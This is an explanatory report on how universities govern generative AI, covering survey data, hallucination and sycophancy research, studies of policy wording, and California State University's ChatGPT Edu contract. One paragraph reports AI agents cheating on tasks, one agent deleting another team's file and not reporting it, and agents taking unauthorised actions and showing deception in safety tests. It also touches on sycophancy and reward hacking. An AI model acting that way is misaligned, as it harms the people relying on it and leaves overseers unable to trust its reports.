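# How universities govern generative AI in research and student work

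## What universities have to decide about generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a request. Most of the tools that concern universities run on large language models. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to continue a passage, then train them further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made such a model available to anyone with a browser. Students and staff adopted these tools faster than universities wrote rules for them.

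*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom used AI in some way and 94% used it to help with assessed work. That help varied widely, from explaining a concept (61% of students) to producing text that students put straight into their work (12%). Reported use was lower in the US and Canada, where 65% of students said they used AI in their learning and 54% of faculty in their teaching, according to the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026). The worldwide figures in that report are 88% and 77%, but they probably reflect Latin America more than other regions. The report has 45,398 responses and draws on the Council's *AI in Higher Education LATAM Survey 2026* (2026), which collected over 30,000 in Latin America.

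Many faculty members who use AI do so grudgingly, to cope with shrinking institutional support, according to an American Association of University Professors report described in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use, Report Finds* (Whitford, 2026).

### How language models come to err

A language model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building an answer one fragment at a time. This procedure does not look up facts. Many products add a web search and put the retrieved pages in the text that the model continues. This helps, but the model can still produce a sentence that the pages do not support.

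*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how hallucinations, false or invented output that reads as fact, arise. The argument begins with which facts a model can learn from patterns. Spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, so unless the training text contained that birthday often enough, the model has only the general format of a date to go on.

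They derived a lower bound on errors from this. Any language model can be used to classify sentences as valid or false, by counting a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. Where there is no pattern to learn, the classifier does badly, so the model must also generate errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

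A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape the bound, so later training could in principle fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns zero, so developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are tuning it to guess. When the researchers asked a leading open model of 2025 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if known, it gave three different wrong dates.

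Scholarly references follow a familiar format, but the format does not determine which combinations of names, year, journal and page numbers exist, so a generative AI model can produce a plausible reference to a paper that does not. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that training is a further cause. Developers train models on human preferences, which reward answers that look well supported, and an invented citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not check it. The more common view is that the models lack the knowledge, and that larger models and better retrieval will fix this.

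Language models still fabricate references when they cannot search the web. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, without web search, the share of fabricated references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% depending on the model. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and only 31.8% were correct in every field that the researchers checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time.

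General knowledge tests show the same trade-off between answering and abstaining. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, of 43. That implies it answered about 24% of the questions wrong and abstained on only about 9%. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% correctly on a newer version of the test. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model can score well on it by abstaining. A version of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate on the newer test, at 4%, and a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters was close behind, at 8%.

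Language models also tend to go along with the user's mistakes. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) defines as a model aligning its response with the user's belief even when that belief is illogical or false. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models exercises with a wrong answer suggested by the user, and varied the justification for that answer. The most damaging justification was a plausible mistake that another model had made on the same exercise. Having the models reason step by step did not clearly protect against this. This is a concern for teaching because students also make plausible mistakes.

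Researchers disagree about why models tend to agree with users. One explanation, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises, is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes this explanation. It measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one after the user objects.

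An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, so its errors have effects beyond the text it produces. The security company Gray Swan publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon, a November 2026 model, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026) reported rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and described one example: an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK safety evaluation had found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

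An imperfectly aligned tool does not reliably behave as its users and the institution want. Capable current language models still sometimes invent sources, endorse a user's errors or exceed their instructions. The evidence is strongest for invented sources and for agents that exceed their instructions. The May and June 2026 studies of sycophancy predate the newest models, which may do better or worse. An imperfectly aligned tool can still be good at its job, and this makes it awkward to govern, because someone who has seen four right answers in a row has less reason to check the fifth.

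### What a university governs, and who decides

In practice, universities decide on access to AI tools first, because it requires a signed contract. IT and procurement departments usually choose the products and negotiate terms, under the university's leadership. For *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, EDUCAUSE, the US association for university IT, asked 1,960 staff and faculty in autumn 2025 who decides on AI policy for their work. Of the respondents, 59% named institution-wide leadership, 53% named IT and 38% named an AI committee. These figures add up to well over 100%, so at many institutions several bodies share the authority.

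Estimates of how many universities have an AI strategy depend on the survey question. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 92% of respondents said that their institution had a work-related AI strategy, but piloting a few tools was enough to count as an element of one. *From AI Use to Funding Cuts* (Whitford, 2026) reported on a survey of 376 US provosts, the chief academic officers. About seven in ten used AI at least weekly in their own work, and one in ten said that their institution had a centralised AI strategy.

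Universities also have to decide which data each AI tool may process. A tool that is fine for drafting a seminar announcement may be unlawful for summarising a student's medical note. Many universities use a data classification scheme to sort data by sensitivity and specify which tools may process each class. Privacy and information security staff generally run the scheme. In Europe, a data protection officer advises on it, but the university is responsible for the decision.

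Two laws shape much of what universities can decide. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives students at federally funded institutions the right to see their education records, and generally bars the institution from disclosing those records without the student's written consent. As an exception, a university may share records with a contractor that performs a service for it if the university keeps direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains them.

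The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, and requires a legal basis and a stated purpose for it. An organisation that passes such data to a supplier must bind the supplier by contract. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a structured study of the risks and how to reduce them.

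Authority over student work is far more scattered. Faculty senates, the elected bodies through which academics help run many universities, commonly help set the general rules on student misconduct in assessed work. Individual lecturers then decide what their courses allow. A spokesperson for the advisory committee at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) told the student newspaper that a university-wide policy was unlikely, that professors may allow, restrict or prohibit AI, and that the committee does not review their choices (Daily Bruin, *Harmful or helpful?*, 2026). One UCLA economist permits AI for exam preparation but forbids it in take-home essays, so the rule can change within a single course.

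Elsewhere the same arrangement seems to have come about more by default. *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much*, an essay from the University of Kansas Center for Teaching Excellence, says US universities have largely ceded these decisions to faculty, who often lack the time and support to make them. In England, *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), which drew on conversations with nearly 100 students and more than 200 staff, found that individual staff and departments had driven most of the innovation and that there were big gaps at the institutional level, including on assessment.

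Lecturers know what an assignment is supposed to teach, which is a decent reason to let them set the rules on AI, but students may then face several sets of rules in a week. The Digital Education Council reported that 57% of students lack adequate guidance on AI in assessments. That figure overstates the problem a little, since it includes the 30% who said that instructors explain the rules clearly for some of their assessments. Students also worry about being wrongly accused, particularly where a university relies on AI detectors, which estimate the likelihood that a machine wrote a text.

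For research, the university's research integrity office normally receives complaints of misconduct and arranges an investigation. The definition of misconduct it applies covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and usually requires some degree of intent or negligence. In some countries a national board rules on serious cases.

These responsibilities are divided less clearly in practice than on an organisation chart. Suppose a doctoral student pastes interview transcripts into a personal chatbot account, then copies a reference the chatbot invented into a thesis chapter. IT, the data protection officer, the supervisor and the integrity office are each responsible for part of this case, but none of them sees all of it.

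### Four ways to supply a tool

A university can leave people to find their own tools. It can buy a site licence, a contract that gives all or most members access to a vendor's product. It can build a gateway, its own interface that passes requests to commercial models under the university's contract. Or it can self-host, running a model on computers that it or a shared academic computing centre controls. Self-hosting depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

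| Route | Who sees the data | Who pays | Who can alter the tool's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provision | The vendor, under its consumer terms | The user, or nobody on a free plan | The vendor, and the user through account settings |
| Site licence | The vendor, under terms that the university agreed | The university, typically per user or as a flat fee | The vendor; university administrators can switch some features on or off |
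| Gateway | The university, then the vendor, which need not learn who asked | The university, typically by volume of use | The vendor changes the models; the university picks among them and can add standing instructions and filters |
| Self-hosting | The university or the computing centre | The university or its funders, for machines, power and staff | Whoever runs the model, who can freeze a version, replace it or train it further |

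Stephenson and Armstrong found that 38% of UK undergraduates said their institution provided generative AI tools, up from 9% in 2024, while 55% said it did not. Students most often named ChatGPT, followed by Microsoft Copilot, and some listed models that universities had developed in-house. These answers are weak evidence of what universities have contracted for, because a student who names ChatGPT may mean a paid licence or just permission to use the free version, and basic Copilot comes with the Office subscription that many universities already have.

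Buying an AI tool does not stop people from using others. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 56% of respondents had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide, although only 10% said their institution offered none of the tools they wanted. Even a careful contract therefore protects only the data that people enter into the product it covers.

Universities can also overestimate how much control self-hosting gives them over a model's behaviour. They can keep the model unchanged between September and the January exams, which a site licence may not allow, but they cannot train it to stop hallucinating. In the biomedical reference test, results for open-weight and proprietary models overlapped, but when a developer supplied several sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. A university with modest hardware may have to run a small model.

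The following cases come from places that have had to settle one of these questions. California State University bought ChatGPT for everyone, and the University of California later reached its own system-wide agreement with OpenAI, so two large public purchasers in one state can be compared. German universities, by contrast, run models on their own machines, and Dutch data protection assessments examine how far a vendor's promises about data can be trusted. One Australian university relied on detecting AI in coursework, and another turned to supervised assessment. Rulings from Denmark, Sweden and Hong Kong deal with researchers whose references did not exist. These institutions are not a representative sample. The report includes them because they made different choices about the same kind of tool, and because outsiders can examine their contracts, assessments and rulings.

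## What university policies say and what they leave out

Universities have spread their rules on AI across codes of conduct, IT pages, teaching advice and individual syllabi. LaFrance (2026), in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gathered about 400 such documents from 50 flagship universities, the leading public university in each US state. LaFrance searched for them in January 2025 and updated the search that August, then read the documents for recurring themes and counted how many universities had each feature. LaFrance also used ChatGPT to suggest other readings and checked those against the original documents.

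All 50 universities leave decisions about students' use of AI to individual courses, and 44 offer lecturers sample statements for a syllabus. Central administrators concentrate on data and products, and 46 universities recommend or require approved tools. Only 17 mention AI in their academic integrity codes, the rules that define cheating. The other 33 would have to base an accusation on older wording about unauthorised help. LaFrance concludes that the universities have converged on one arrangement, in which lecturers keep authority over teaching and administrators take charge of legal risk.

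Díaz, Linio and colleagues (2026) compared 91 university AI policies in *Beyond Detection* to prepare one for their own university, the Technical University of Madrid. The policies came from an online collection, and 75 were American. The researchers checked each policy for 12 themes, and a policy could contain several. They found conditional permission in 42 policies, delegation to the instructor in 30, total prohibition in 14, data protection in 13 and the accuracy of AI output in 3. Probably fewer than 14 of these universities ban AI outright, because the researchers classified only 10 policies as restrictive overall, and those included policies that merely list "no AI" as an option.

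Only 13 of 91 policies address data protection, yet 46 of 50 flagship universities have approved tools. These findings seem inconsistent, probably because the two studies collected different documents. LaFrance searched whole websites, including the IT pages, whereas most of the Madrid collection deals with teaching and only 16% of it touches on budgets, infrastructure or other operational matters. Many universities therefore do have data rules, but a lecturer who reads only the teaching policy will not find them.

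In *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) examined guidelines from 43 universities in 12 countries, nearly all of them in the top 100 of a world ranking. Three researchers drew up a list of codes from the documents of 15 universities. After some refinement, two of them separately applied the list to 22 more guidelines and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

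Thirty of the 43 universities discussed personal or sensitive information. Eight mentioned malicious use, and four mentioned vulnerabilities such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards. Some guidelines were vague even about data. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore forbids uploading "confidential or sensitive information" and refers readers to a national law and an internal policy, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ties its rule to the risk levels in its data classification scheme. The IT departments' documents, which the team collected for 19 universities, were more concrete. All the teaching guidelines date from 2024, so some of these gaps may have closed.

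Most policies are also softly worded, according to *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (Manikonda and Outlaw, 2026). Manikonda and Outlaw used a program to collect AI policies from US research universities, checked the results by hand and kept 130. Weak words, such as "may" and "can", outnumbered strong ones, such as "must" and "prohibited", in 95% of the policies. This is a crude measure of strictness, since it counts "may" as weak even in "students may not use AI", and "can" as weak in a warning that AI can make mistakes. But the result fits their observation that several universities call these texts guidelines rather than policies.

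Manikonda and Outlaw found separate business school policies at only eight of the 130 universities. They turned each policy into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed how closely each school's vector pointed in the same direction as its university's, with 1 meaning the same direction. The scores ran from 0.59 to 0.99, and only the schools at Berkeley and Northwestern closely matched their universities. The university policies focused on data security and procurement, while the schools' policies focused on which tools to use and how to teach with them. Manikonda and Outlaw call this a misalignment, but a student can obey both a university's rule about confidential data and a school's rule about coursework.

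### Applying the rules to the same conduct

Two universities can both permit AI "under certain conditions" and still give opposite answers about the same student. Counting the themes in their policies will not reveal this. Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, tested for such disagreements by applying 15 vignettes (short fixed descriptions of a case) to the public rules of 20 Australian universities, which gave 300 combinations.

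Twelve vignettes combine four amounts of AI help with three levels of honesty. The help is an outline, a rewrite of the student's language, one AI-drafted paragraph or most of a first draft. The student discloses the help, does not mention it or makes a false declaration. In the other three, a student finds sources with AI and checks them, submits references that AI invented, or discloses using an AI outline although the assignment bans AI.

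Poudyal collected 138 documents on 21 and 22 July 2026, of which 59 were binding rules and 79 were guidance. Binding rules took precedence, so guidance could fill a gap in them but could not override a specific rule. Claude Code, an AI agent, helped find the relevant passages and propose classifications, and Poudyal reviewed the 201 combinations that looked doubtful.

The documents were clear in about half of the 300 combinations, prohibiting the conduct in 120 and permitting it under conditions in 27. In another 97, a rule might have applied but its scope was ambiguous, and in 56 the documents were insufficient or contradictory. No combination counted as clearly permitted, but any duty to disclose or to ask first was enough to make a permission conditional.

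| What the student did | Permitted with conditions | Possible breach | Clearly prohibited | No supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed an AI outline | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Disclosed an AI rewrite of their language | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Disclosed one AI-drafted paragraph | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Disclosed a mostly AI-written first draft | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Found sources with AI, then checked them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
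| Submitted references that AI invented | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Disclosed an AI outline despite a ban in the assignment | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

*Number of universities, out of 20, in each category for seven of the 15 vignettes.*

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A second coder, who used no AI and could not see the first classifications, coded 75 of the combinations and agreed with Poudyal on 43 (kappa = 0.395). In 21 of the 32 disagreements, the second coder found a clear prohibition or a conditional permission where Poudyal had found ambiguity or no answer, so the rules may be somewhat clearer than the headline figures suggest. But students will probably interpret the rules no more consistently than these two coders, who shared a codebook.

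Poudyal used normalised Shannon entropy to measure how much the universities differed, H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5), where pᵢ is the share of universities in category i. H is 0 if all 20 universities fall into one category and 1 if they spread evenly over all five. It was highest, at 0.80, for disclosed rewriting and for a disclosed AI paragraph. It was only 0.38 for checked source-finding, because 16 of the 20 universities fell into the same category, having no answer. This gap is awkward because universities routinely tell students to check what AI gives them.

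University rules are clearer about AI-written text in the finished essay than about AI help in preparing it. Existing rules on authorship and editing often cover a generated paragraph, but few of them deal with planning. Rules against fabrication also cover invented references, so a university can penalise these without an AI policy. This makes it less alarming that only three of the 91 policies in the Madrid study discuss accuracy. Students may still need a warning that AI tools invent references. In *Using artificial intelligence tools responsibly*, the University of Sydney warns students that they risk an academic integrity breach if they cite non-existent references because they did not check AI output.

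Disclosure often did not affect how a use was classified. For language rewriting, 14 of the 20 classifications were the same whether or not the student disclosed it. A student can disclose a use that was never allowed, and some uses that a university allows must still be disclosed.

### One outline at three universities

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay outline, writes the essay from it and declares this when submitting it. The assignment instructions don't mention AI.

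At Curtin University in Perth, the student has probably broken the rules. *How to navigate Gen AI tools at Curtin* requires students to get permission from the unit coordinator, who runs the course, before using AI for an assignment, including for outlines. Declaring the outline afterwards does not replace permission, because Curtin requires both.

*Using AI in learning and assessments*, from RMIT University in Melbourne, says students should check the assessment brief, the course website and the course guide, and ask a coordinator if the position is unclear. RMIT does not specify whether a student commits a breach by using AI to outline an assignment after finding nothing in the brief and not asking. Other parts of the page suggest that it may be allowed. RMIT lists brainstorming among the uses that students must acknowledge, and suggests asking AI to break an assignment into stages. A student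 who asked but had no reply by the night before the deadline would still not know whether the outline was allowed.

Poudyal found that the binding rules at Curtin and RMIT did not mention AI in any of the 15 cases. Yet only one case lacked a supported answer at Curtin, compared with ten at RMIT. The difference arose because Curtin had a short piece of guidance, which RMIT lacked, setting a default for courses that do not address AI.

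A default can also favour the student. Under the University of Sydney's *Academic integrity*, students may use AI in unsupervised assessments if they acknowledge it appropriately, so the declared outline would be allowed there. Poudyal calls Curtin's kind of system permission-gated and Sydney's disclosure-based. At each of these extremes, Poudyal found that at most one case in 15 lacked a supported answer.

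Guidance is easier to update than a binding rule, but universities do not always keep their pages consistent. On a second page, *GenAI use at Curtin*, Curtin University tells students that AI use "varies by unit" and that they should consult their coordinator. A student who read only that page would be in roughly the same position as the RMIT student. Curtin also warns on the first page that unpermitted AI text is likely to trigger Turnitin, the plagiarism-checking software, although it switched off Turnitin's AI detection in January 2026. Outright conflict between documents is fairly rare, however. Poudyal recorded it in 24 of the 300 combinations.

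### Requiring a rule without choosing one

The University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada has addressed silence about generative AI by requiring lecturers to take a position. Since 1 September 2026, its *Content and Distribution of Course Syllabi* has required every syllabus to include a statement clarifying how students may or may not use generative AI in work they submit. Lecturers must normally provide the syllabus in the first week of class. Departments can add statements, but university policy overrides anything in a syllabus that conflicts with it. UBC Okanagan's *Syllabus statements on academic integrity and generative AI* describes a parallel rule from that campus's senate.

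UBC does not prescribe what the required syllabus statement on AI should permit. The UBC Centre for Teaching, Learning and Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Syllabus Language* treats AI use as a decision for the course or programme, and advises lecturers to be specific about each assignment, give their reasons and explain how students should disclose any use. The requirement should leave fewer syllabuses without a statement on AI, but the rules still differ between courses. The syllabus policy itself sets no default for a course whose lecturer forgets the statement.

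Brown University in Rhode Island has not yet decided whether it wants a common rule. The *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), published in July, draws on 16 months of work by faculty and staff. The committee gathered feedback from nearly 700 people and used language models run on local machines to review nearly 3,000 syllabi from the academic years 2023–24 and 2024–25. More than half of the syllabi had no policy on AI. The rest ranged from complete integration to total prohibition, according to the provost's summary, *GAITL Report and Next Steps for GenAI* (2026). The syllabi were one to three years old by then, and lecturers may have added policies since.

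The committee recommended university-wide baseline rules, with departments and lecturers free to set different standards. It also proposed updating the academic codes to cover AI. The provost, Francis Doyle, did not adopt the baseline straight away. In August the university gave lecturers sample statements and scheduled a campus discussion for the autumn on whether to have a baseline.

### Lecturers' discretion or a common baseline

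People who want to leave the rules to lecturers mostly point out that disciplines differ. A Brown computer engineering student told the student newspaper that work in the humanities "needs to be your own thoughts", whereas in science and engineering the aim is to build on ideas and get to the answer. Use differs too, with over 70% of students in the life and physical sciences frequently using generative AI in the committee's survey, compared with 41% in the humanities and arts, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026). The other argument is academic freedom, and in Brown University's *Q&A* (2026), Doyle insisted that lecturers have "full agency" to set their own policies.

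But the disciplinary argument supports rules for each discipline, not for each lecturer. If chemistry and history need different rules, their departments could write them, and two historians teaching parallel courses would need another reason to set different rules. Few academic units seem to have written their own, judging by the eight business schools among 130 universities. In practice, universities tend to leave the rules to individual lecturers rather than departments.

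One argument for a baseline is that varying rules confuse students. The same Brown student said of the professors' rules that "nobody has a clue of what to do". In a small survey at Brandeis University in Massachusetts, 77% of students said AI policies differed between their courses, according to The Justice's *As Brandeis clarifies its generative AI policies, some questions remain among students* (2026). A use of AI that one lecturer encourages can be misconduct in another's class. Some of the Brandeis students suggested setting expectations at department level.

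Differing rules do much less harm when lecturers write them down. All 20 Australian universities treated an explicit ban in the assignment as decisive, which is the best evidence for local discretion. But discretion only helps if lecturers use it, and in more than half of the Brown syllabi they had not. Michael Littman, Brown's associate provost for AI, doubts that one campus-wide rule could fit every class, but points out that it is hard to hold students to a standard nobody has stated.

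The two positions are compatible if the university sets a default that lecturers can change. It must still choose between prohibiting AI and allowing it with disclosure. Either default would have settled the outline case, but each has a drawback. If AI is prohibited by default, students must ask permission even for trivial help, and lecturers must answer them. If it is allowed with disclosure, students may take an acknowledgement as permission to hand in text they did not write. Brandeis prohibits AI when the instructor has given no official guidance.

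### Whether anyone follows the rules

These studies examined collections of written university policies. None observed students at work or misconduct panels reaching decisions, and Poudyal declines to predict what either will do.

*From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) examines whether lecturers at a small private US university included the AI statement it has required in every syllabus since 2023. Several coders checked over 3,300 syllabi from five semesters for the required wording. The share of syllabi without an AI policy fell from 19% (107 of 550) in autumn 2023 to 3% (23 of 866) in autumn 2025. The university did not collect a syllabus for every course, and lecturers who fail to hand one in may also be more likely to skip the statement.

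Lecturers there also became less restrictive. Complete bans fell from 57% of syllabi in autumn 2023 to 22% two years later. Part of that drop reflects a change in the form. From autumn 2024, lecturers could set a different rule for each assignment, and the university declared some uses, such as brainstorming and personal study, acceptable for all students. But the share was 33% in the first semester under the new form, so lecturers continued to move away from bans after the change.

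Students can have AI statements in their syllabuses and still not know their university's default rule. Of the 31 students who answered The Justice's survey, 87% said that all or most of their courses had an AI statement, but only 42% (13 students) knew that Brandeis prohibits AI use unless a professor has given written permission. And 68% thought they could use AI to find sources if they then read and cited the originals, which the default also prohibits. Brandeis had emailed its revised rules to all students a month earlier. The survey percentages are rough because so few students responded.

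Some lecturers have stopped relying on rules for unsupervised work. Robert Serrano, an economics professor at Brown, found students using AI to cheat on a take-home exam. He changed the testing policy and no longer counts homework towards the final grade.

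## California State University buys ChatGPT for everyone

California State University (CSU) is the largest public four-year university system in the United States, with about 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff on 22 campuses. Like the flagship universities, it leaves lecturers to decide whether students may use AI in their courses. But in January 2025 its central administration bought ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to educational institutions, for all students, faculty and staff.

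### A deal without competing bids

CSU agreed to an 18-month, $16.92 million contract without seeking bids. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* quotes internal CSU documents. In December 2024, CSU planners described a partnership with OpenAI as a huge branding opportunity. In a 2025 document, officials were advised to explain the lack of bidding by saying that OpenAI was "uniquely positioned" to meet CSU's needs. Ed Clark, CSU's chief information officer, replied that the planning document showed how thoughtfully CSU had approached the choice, and that OpenAI was the most cost-effective option.

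Clark told the news site CalMatters that CSU had negotiated with several companies, following recommendations from an AI committee of students, faculty and staff (*Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*, 2026, republished by Piedmont Exedra). Because there were no public bids, outsiders must rely on CSU's account of how the offers compared.

The two sides signed the deal on 17 January 2025. CSU disclosed it at a trustees' meeting later that month and announced it in February. Katie Karroum, a vice president of the Cal State Student Association, which represents all CSU students, learned of it from the press release. Faculty leaders said it surprised them too.

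The administration had consulted individual faculty members but not their union, the California Faculty Association. In The Orion's *Chatting it up with high-priced bots*, a CSU spokesperson said that using AI was voluntary, so it did not change anyone's terms of employment. Robin Averbeck, an organiser in the union's Chico chapter, said most faculty knew nothing of the initiative until it was announced. Averbeck wanted departments to decide whether their students get AI tools. These accounts can both be true, because a committee can recommend buying AI tools without the union or the student association knowing that a contract is about to be signed.

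### What OpenAI promised

The contract bars OpenAI from training any model, its own or anyone else's, on what CSU's users type, upload or receive. OpenAI also may not use this content to improve its services unless CSU explicitly agrees. But a data processing addendum, which prevails over the main text if they conflict, lets OpenAI use information derived from users' personal data to improve its "systems and services" once the information no longer identifies anyone. It is unclear whether such improvement could include training.

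CalMatters tested ChatGPT Edu at CSU and found that it did not share conversations for training by default, but that users could opt in. This seems to conflict with the contract. The ban on training has no exception for users who consent, and the clause on improving services refers to CSU's consent rather than a student's.

OpenAI keeps users' personal data for as long as the contract runs, though CSU can demand its destruction at any time. When the contract ends, OpenAI has 30 days to let CSU export the data, destroy its own copies and certify the destruction in writing. Chico State's chief information officer told The Orion that nobody would actively monitor conversations, but that the university could access detailed use data to investigate violations of its policies, among other reasons. That might deter students who worry about being accused of cheating. Student representatives from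 the campuses told Karroum in October 2025 that they were concerned about unfair accusations and the sharing of chatbot data.

CSU's contract with OpenAI assigns the chatbot's output to the CSU trustees. This settles ownership only between CSU and OpenAI, not between the university and a professor or student who uses the chatbot.

OpenAI warrants that the service will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. It does not guarantee the accuracy of output and disclaims liability for it, and CSU accepts sole responsibility for evaluating the accuracy of the output it uses. If ChatGPT produces a fake reference and a student loses marks for citing it, CSU has no obvious claim under the contract. For most other claims, each side's liability is capped at the amount CSU paid in the preceding 12 months, though the cap does not apply to gross negligence or breaches of confidentiality.

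CSU got much stronger terms on data security than on accuracy. OpenAI must report an unauthorised disclosure within 72 hours, reimburse CSU's costs of dealing with it and carry $10 million of cyber insurance, but CSU has essentially no remedy for wrong answers. CSU probably didn't negotiate badly, because no vendor can currently guarantee that a language model's output is true, while a vendor can control who has access to a database.

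OpenAI may also update the service during the contract. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, CSU may end the contract and receive a partial refund. An update that caused the model to produce more made-up references might not count as such a reduction.

With a few exceptions, either side could end the contract early only if the other became insolvent or failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days. CSU could also end it if the state legislature did not provide the money. The contract did not renew automatically, so CSU had to decide by the end of June 2026 whether to continue.

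### A sceptical community that uses AI

In autumn 2025, researchers at San Diego State University, a CSU campus, invited every student and employee in the system to take an anonymous survey on AI. California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026) summarises the 94,060 responses, of which 80,626 came from students, 6,085 from faculty and 7,349 from other staff. About 18% of the system's roughly 530,000 students and employees responded. Participation was voluntary, so people with an interest in AI or strong views about it may be overrepresented.

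San Diego State is also overrepresented in the results. It had surveyed its students about AI since 2023, and its *AI Survey* page reports that 38% of the campus responded in 2025. That implies a response rate of about 16% across the rest of the system.

| | Students | Faculty | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 53% | 59% | 64% |
| Use ChatGPT | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Are sceptical that AI benefits education | 65% | 59% | – |
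| Report a positive effect on their learning or work | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| Report a negative effect | 35% | 52% | – |
| Say it is necessary to verify AI output | 88% | 97% | 94% |

*Results of the autumn 2025 survey, as given by CSU and NPR. A dash means that neither gives a figure.*

Among students, 64% reported a positive effect on their learning and 65% were sceptical about AI in education, so at least 29% said both. A student can find a chatbot useful for a problem set and still doubt that it improves education. The survey asked about positive and negative effects in separate questions, and at least 8% of faculty reported both.

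Clark told NPR that the survey showed strong support for AI, since majorities reported positive effects. The opponents' petition cites polling of CSU students in which majorities worried about AI's impact on creativity and the environment. The survey is weak evidence for or against the contract because it did not ask whether CSU should pay for ChatGPT.

CSU's summary of the survey states in large type that 97% of faculty "say they verify AI output", but further down it reports that the same 97% say verification is *necessary*. People who think AI output needs checking may still not check it, so the survey does not establish how often anyone at CSU does.

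Of the faculty surveyed, 69% said they gave students specific guidance on using AI effectively and responsibly, but CalMatters reported that 67% of students felt their professors did not teach them to use it effectively. Some of the guidance may consist of rules about what is allowed rather than instruction in using AI well. Faculty who give guidance may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

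### Who used the licence

NPR reported that about a quarter of students who used ChatGPT used the version CSU had bought for them, while the vast majority used the free one. That quarter is roughly one in five of all student respondents. More than half of faculty and two-thirds of staff used ChatGPT through university accounts, a higher rate than among students.

Account numbers from the same period are consistent with this. According to The Orion, just over 140,000 people had activated accounts by September 2025, about 27% of those entitled to one. A year later, *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) cited EdSource in putting activation at roughly 47%, which would be about 250,000 accounts. Use had probably grown since the survey, but people who activate an account don't necessarily use it regularly. One student at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo told the Los Angeles Times that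 he had used his only once.

The first licence gave students only a modest reason to switch from free accounts. According to Cal State Fullerton's *ChatGPT General FAQ*, users could send ten messages every five hours to GPT-4o, the better of the two models available at the time, and unlimited messages to a smaller one. CSU could raise a user's limit for an extra $5.50 a month. The licence also included data analysis, web browsing and stronger privacy. A student who mostly wanted quick explanations and already had a free account full of old conversations might not have noticed much difference.

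Low uptake also makes the licence cost more per active account than its list price. From July 2025, CSU paid $2.50 a month for each of 500,000 users. With 140,000 active accounts, that came to almost $9 a month per active account, and with 250,000 it would be $5.

Even fewer people completed the voluntary training courses that CSU offers through a website called AI Commons. As of April 2026, only 0.7% of students (about 3,300 people) and 16% of faculty had finished them, CalMatters reported, based on data from a CSU spokesperson. Few students finished the courses although about half of those in the survey said they wanted formal training in AI. Some students presumably learned about AI in class or at campus workshops instead.

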